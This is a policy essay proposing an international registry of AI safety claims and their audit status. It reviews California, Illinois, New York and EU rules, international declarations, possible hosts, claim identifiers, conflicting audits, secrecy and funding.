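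A certificate can also stop applying when the product is updated. The Windows 2000 certificate covered a particular service pack and configuration, so a customer who installed a later security fix was no longer using exactly the version the laboratory had evaluated, but without the fix, the computer was less safe. AI developers can change a model without changing its name and without the customer doing anything. A registry would need a quick repeat test for minor updates and a full audit for major ones, so that customers don't have to choose between the audited version and the safer one.

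## Laws and institutions that could support a shared registry

Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the legal form of their audit method to vary by jurisdiction. An EU regulator could require an audit as evidence before a model's release, while in the United States the method might be a voluntary standard. They suggest attaching the claim registry to the safety documents that some laws already require developers to publish.

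Several American states now have laws of that last kind. The table shows what each main rule makes public and who decides what an audit must examine.

| Rule | What the public can see | Who writes it | Who sets the scope of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | The auditors themselves | The law or contract behind each audit |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for designating expert auditors | A state agency | The company and the auditor |
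| Illinois SB 315 | Redacted audit reports, and summaries of risk assessments | The auditor writes the reports and the developer writes the summaries | The statute |
| New York RAISE Act | Summaries of risk assessments | The developer | No audit required |
| EU AI Act, database | High-risk systems | The provider of each system | The Act, where it requires an outside assessment |
| EU AI Act, reports on general-purpose models | At most a summary | The developer | A code of practice, in outline |

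None of these rules creates a public list of individual claims with their audit status. The summaries in Illinois and New York will contain claims, but nobody has to separate them, number them or record which ones an outsider has checked.

### California registers the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The register will list each auditor's certifications, the state laws it audits under and its standard procedure, excluding trade secrets. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register.

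A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If OpenAI asked METR to check the Codex comparison, that probably wouldn't be a covered audit, and METR wouldn't have to register to do it.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor to write a report for the audited company that describes any matters within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. A reader looking for selective auditing would want this information, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor only has to keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

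AB 1405's independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors also can't have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. That could be a problem for a firm like Accenture, which has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools, if it wanted to do a covered audit at Anthropic. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version stops them only during the audit.

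GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the other law, which lets the same agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028. Each designated organisation reports every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but doesn't have to report its audit results. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, and no company has to hire one of these organisations.

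SB 813 resembles the Fathom proposal that Scholl criticised, but the law as passed doesn't give certified developers the partial protection from lawsuits that Fathom proposed. If an AI system harms someone, a court can consider that the company had an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to look for a lenient verifier than they would under Fathom's plan.

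Neither law settles what counts as an adequate audit. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but many safety claims have no such standards. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should set them, and whether it should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems. The group's deadline is November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

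### Illinois fixes what the auditor must examine

California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI safety, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois House passed the bill containing this requirement by 110 votes to none.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

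The auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the act. That section lists ten subjects a developer's safety framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of the model's files and risks from using the model inside the company, so a developer can't restrict the audit to the subjects it feels sure about. Of the state laws discussed here, this one does the most to limit selective auditing.

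The auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote, much as a vendor can write its own security target under the Common Criteria. If a company set its danger threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it, the auditor could still truthfully report that the company complied. Stelling and colleagues gave the median safety framework 18% on their criteria, so full compliance with a typical framework might be only weak evidence of safety.

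The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor has to report on compliance with the entire section, so read literally, the law requires the audit to cover whether those statements are true. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the duty more narrowly, as an audit of the framework requirements. If the literal reading prevailed, an auditor would have to check at least some of the safety claims in a system card, and the law would come much closer to supporting a claim registry.

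Even then, it would leave out many claims about smaller harms, such as lost files, which most customers are more likely to face. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's claim that Astra gets fewer severe flags than its predecessor on coding tasks would count only if OpenAI used it as evidence about a disaster of that size.

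The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its own risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. These summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". A registry could import them automatically, which would save its staff a lot of reading, but the staff would still have to separate the claims if a developer put twenty in one paragraph.

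### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the basic contents of the transparency report that every frontier developer must publish with a new model. Most are simple facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

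Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Two large states therefore already have a common format. A reader could learn from such a report that an outside evaluator took part, but not necessarily which claims the evaluator checked.

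The EU's AI Act requires providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to register those systems in an EU database. Most entries are public. Each includes the system's purpose and the provider's declaration that the system conforms to the law. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider makes this declaration based on its own assessment. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

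General-purpose models such as Astra come under different rules. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks, tests and safeguards for each of their most powerful models. The public gets a summary at most. Under the code, independent evaluators should take part except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. A registry entry could record which exception a developer used.

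### Penalties for false safety claims

California, New York and Illinois all prohibit certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the fine in Illinois is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendments, reported that New York's attorney general can also sue large developers for false statements.

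The EU's penalties mainly cover information given to regulators. A developer of a general-purpose model that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This could far exceed an Illinois fine, but it doesn't apply to a statement in a system card that the developer never gave the Commission.

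A registry could make the Illinois ban easier to enforce. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and an audit finds that it can. The developer may have believed the claim at first, but if it repeats the claim after the audit appears in the registry, it will have a much harder time arguing that it acted in good faith.

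The same exception gives developers a reason to avoid audits. A company that has never let anyone check a doubtful claim can say it knew of no evidence against the claim. A court might decide that refusing a cheap and practical audit was unreasonable, but no court has had the chance to rule on this yet. The registry could at least record the refusal so that a prosecutor would know about it.

False-statement laws make vague claims safer for the developer than specific ones. An attorney general could check "the model failed all 500 attempts" against the company's records, but would find it hard to prove that "very low alignment risk" was false. Stronger penalties could therefore make system cards less informative, unless developers also had to report specific results.

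### What governments have promised

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is an international appeal led by Finland and Norway in September 2026. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The appeal asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, but it doesn't mention a public record of safety claims.

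The copy published on 21 September has signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the President of the European Commission. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Support had grown to nearly 30 countries by October, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

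The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) comes much closer to a shared registry. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a "publicly accessible shared repository", which could include test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

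Nine countries signed, including the UK, France and Japan, which had been absent from the September list. Nine companies also signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

The repository would list findings, so, like a list of audited claims, it would omit any claim that nobody had evaluated. The declaration doesn't specify who decides which findings are sensitive. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them nearly as much freedom as the company policies that Charnock and colleagues quoted.

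Still, the signatories have agreed to a shared public place for results, which the registry proposal lacked. They could turn it into a claim registry by giving every published safety claim an identifier and linking each finding to the claims it bears on. Readers could then also see which claims have no findings.

The United States has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so its effect on selective auditing will depend on what the companies let the auditors see.

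### Who could host it

Vishwarupe and colleagues want AI safety institutes to keep the registry. The institutes already have a network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten initial members included the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Declaration recognises that the network can help make results comparable across countries.

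Members of the network have jointly tested the same models several times and compared their methods, so they have some experience of the work a joint registry would need. The network doesn't keep a list of developers' claims, though. Its members might be uncomfortable keeping one, because an institute that relies on a company's goodwill for early access to models would have to publish whenever that company refused it an audit.

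The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework in which AI developers answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk. The OECD publishes the answers. The framework covers companies from several countries, but the answers are self-reported, and most describe a company's practices rather than the behaviour of a particular model. It would be a reasonable place to collect lists of claims, but it is poorly suited to judging them.

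The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has kept a public register of cloud services called STAR for more than a decade. STAR separates self-assessments (level 1) from assessments by independent auditors (level 2), so buyers can see which kind a company has. An AI registry should copy this distinction. However, a STAR entry covers a service or a company's whole security programme. Companies also choose whether to take part, so a missing company may have poor security or may not have applied.

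Dividing the job would probably work best. The institutes could supply the audit results, and an organisation that doesn't need access to unreleased models could keep the list of claims. That organisation could record a developer's refusal to be audited without worrying about losing access to the next model.

### One claim, one identifier

Suppose that Astra's card contains 20 claims, and that UK AISI and CAISI each audit 5 of them. If each institute uses its own numbering, a reader can't tell at once whether they checked the same 5 claims or 10 different ones. With common identifiers, the reader could immediately see how many of the 20 claims had been audited.

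The identifier would have to refer to the claim's exact wording, the document, its date and the model version. Translation might make "very low risk" slightly stronger or weaker, so the original wording could keep the main identifier, with each translation linked to it. An auditor who tested the English sentence then wouldn't accidentally vouch for the Japanese one.

Common identifiers would also expose developers that go from country to country looking for a lenient audit. If five institutes each had a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a particular false claim, and their mistakes were independent, a developer that tried them one after another would have a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, which would lower the figure. If every institute created an audit record under the common identifier before testing, the other attempts would remain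 visible alongside the pass.

### Accepting another country's audit

Rules for auditors still differ from place to place. Illinois asks for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and experience with technical experts in frontier safety. California lets licensed accountants meet AB 1405's independence rules by following their profession's standards. An accounting firm may be very good at checking whether a company followed a procedure but know little about testing a model for deception.

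Some laws already provide for recognition across jurisdictions. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept audits that companies commissioned for similar requirements elsewhere, if the audits also satisfy California's requirements. Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would go further. As introduced in February, it would treat a developer as having met its publication duties if the developer agreed to be bound by safety and security requirements adopted by the EU, even if no one had checked that it followed them.

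Institutes could begin by accepting one another's test results without accepting the verdicts. If UK AISI runs 500 simulated hacking exercises and CAISI disagrees about what counts as an attack, CAISI can still score the transcripts by its own rule, which would cost much less than repeating the exercises. For a confidential test, UK AISI could score the transcripts by CAISI's rule and share only the totals.

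### When two institutes disagree

Suppose a developer claims that its model deceives users in at most 10% of conversations of a certain kind. UK AISI measures a rate of 4% and marks the claim as confirmed, but CAISI measures 12% and marks it as contradicted.

The institutes should first check that they tested the same version and interpreted the claim in the same way, and then check whether chance could explain the difference in their results. If one found deception in 2 of 50 conversations and the other in 6 of 50, a rough 95% interval for the gap between the two rates runs from about −2.5 to 18.5 percentage points, so the true rates could be equal. If they found it in 8 of 200 and 24 of 200, the interval runs from about 2.7 to 13.3 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

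The institutes could then swap test conditions. If UK AISI also gets about 12% when it uses CAISI's conditions, the conditions explain most of the difference. The model may deceive people more in the situations CAISI chose, in which case both measurements are right. If UK AISI still gets 4%, the institutes should look for a difference in scoring or software, and one of them may have made a mistake.

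The entry should show both results, 4% and 12%, under a heading such as "auditors disagree", with a short description of what differed. If it showed only the average, 8%, the result would be below the claimed maximum, and the registry would mark the claim as confirmed even though it failed under one set of conditions.

A majority vote among institutes would also be a bad way to settle conflicting audits. Three quick audits that used the same weak method would outvote one careful audit, and governments could add friendly auditors to change the result. Each regulator would still have to decide what the conflict means under its own law. France might restrict a model that Canada allowed, and the registry could record both decisions without choosing between them.

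### Secrets and mistakes

Countries have different secrecy laws, so one institute may be unable to publish something that another could. Illinois requires a developer that redacts a document to describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as possible without revealing the secret, and to keep the original text for five years. A registry could ask institutes to do the same whenever they leave a field empty.

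National security might require an institute to delay publishing a verdict. If an entry showed that a safety claim about biological weapons had failed, criminals could learn which model to use. The institute might have to withhold the verdict while the developer fixed the problem, though the registry would still show that an audit had taken place. Because security could also be used as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result, a second institute could examine the evidence to confirm that the delay was justified, and the registry could set a date for reviewing it.

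Institutes will also make mistakes, and a wrong entry could lose a company sales. Under AB 1405, California has to give an auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest a problem before removing the auditor from the register. Developers should have a similar right to see an unfavourable verdict before it appears, but with a fixed deadline. The institute would publish the verdict at the deadline and mark it as contested if the dispute was still open. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the old entry online by objecting until it released a new model.

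The institute that issued a verdict should keep the master copy, and other countries' registers should link to it. If those registers kept their own copies, UK AISI might correct a figure while a buyer in Tokyo went on reading the old one. The registry should also keep the earlier version, because someone may have relied on it when buying the system.

### Who pays for the list

California plans to charge auditors for its register. AB 1405 caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and the agency could charge less, but the fees could still be high if few auditors register. If the scheme cost $1 million a year and 20 auditors had to cover all of it, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small non-profit that accepts no payment from developers might not be able to.

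An international registry shouldn't charge auditors for entries, because that would discourage the audits it exists to record. If the registry cost $10 million a year and ten governments split that equally, each would pay $1 million, about the price of two or three audits at the lowest assurance level. Developers could also contribute. The LegiScan summary of SB 315 includes fees for large developers, and a company can't stop paying a fee set by law after a bad verdict.

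### If a country protects its own companies

Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration. If a government told its institute to stop sharing results about a favoured domestic company, or classified every unfavourable finding, an institute abroad could still list the company's public claims and test the released model through ordinary paid access. But it couldn't inspect internal records, so its audits would fall below even the lowest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

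No government should be able to veto an entry about a company based in its territory. The government could add a reply, and the entry would show that it had declined to share its own findings. Public embarrassment may not worry a government that considers AI a matter of national power, but it might matter more to the company if foreign buyers became reluctant to rely on claims that nobody outside its home country could check.

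Governments can also limit companies' liability. Under the Illinois bill that would recognise EU rules, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A registry entry shouldn't give a company this protection, because developers would then want entries for their legal value and would press the institutes to keep the requirements easy.

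Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could work with California and pool their economic weight to persuade the largest companies. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects an international framework to be very hard to create until the United States has a national one. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law.

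### One central registry or several linked ones

A central registry would use one definition of a claim and one set of labels, and buyers would have only one place to search. It would also be easier to obstruct, because if every member had to approve each change, a single government could stop the registry from adding a new category or removing an abused one. Setting it up might require a treaty, and models could change many times before enough countries ratified it.

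Linked national registers could start sooner, with whichever countries were willing. Each institute would follow its own country's secrecy law, and the others could continue if one withdrew. However, countries might list different things. If one register included every claim in a system card and another listed only audited claims, a search across both would make the second country's developers look much more thoroughly audited than they were.

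One compromise is to split a claim registry's two tasks, listing claims and auditing them, between a central office and national institutes. Listing claims found in public documents requires no secret information or permission from the developer, so a small central office could do it for everyone. It would give each claim an identifier and initially mark it as unaudited. Auditing requires access, legal powers and secrecy, so national institutes would do it and attach their results to the central list. Clinical trial registers similarly share a common minimum record, though each national register also keeps its own list of trials.

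This arrangement would also make it matter less whether listing is compulsory or voluntary, because a company can't stop a public office from quoting its system card. A law would be needed mainly to cover claims that developers make privately to large customers, and to make developers supply lists in a standard format, as Illinois will require for summaries of catastrophic risk.

Compulsory auditing is more controversial. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors can then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a good reason not to demand an audit of every sentence in a system card. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both Californian laws, argues that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from running tests just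 for show.

Their disagreement is partly about which audits the law should require. For a claim about biological weapons, even a minimal audit may be better than letting the developer refuse one, especially if an institute chooses the tests. Customers can discover many ordinary errors themselves, and a company that volunteers for an audit may cooperate more than one that is forced into it. A legislature could therefore require audits of claims about catastrophic risk, as a literal reading of the Illinois act already might, and leave other audits voluntary but still listed in the registry.
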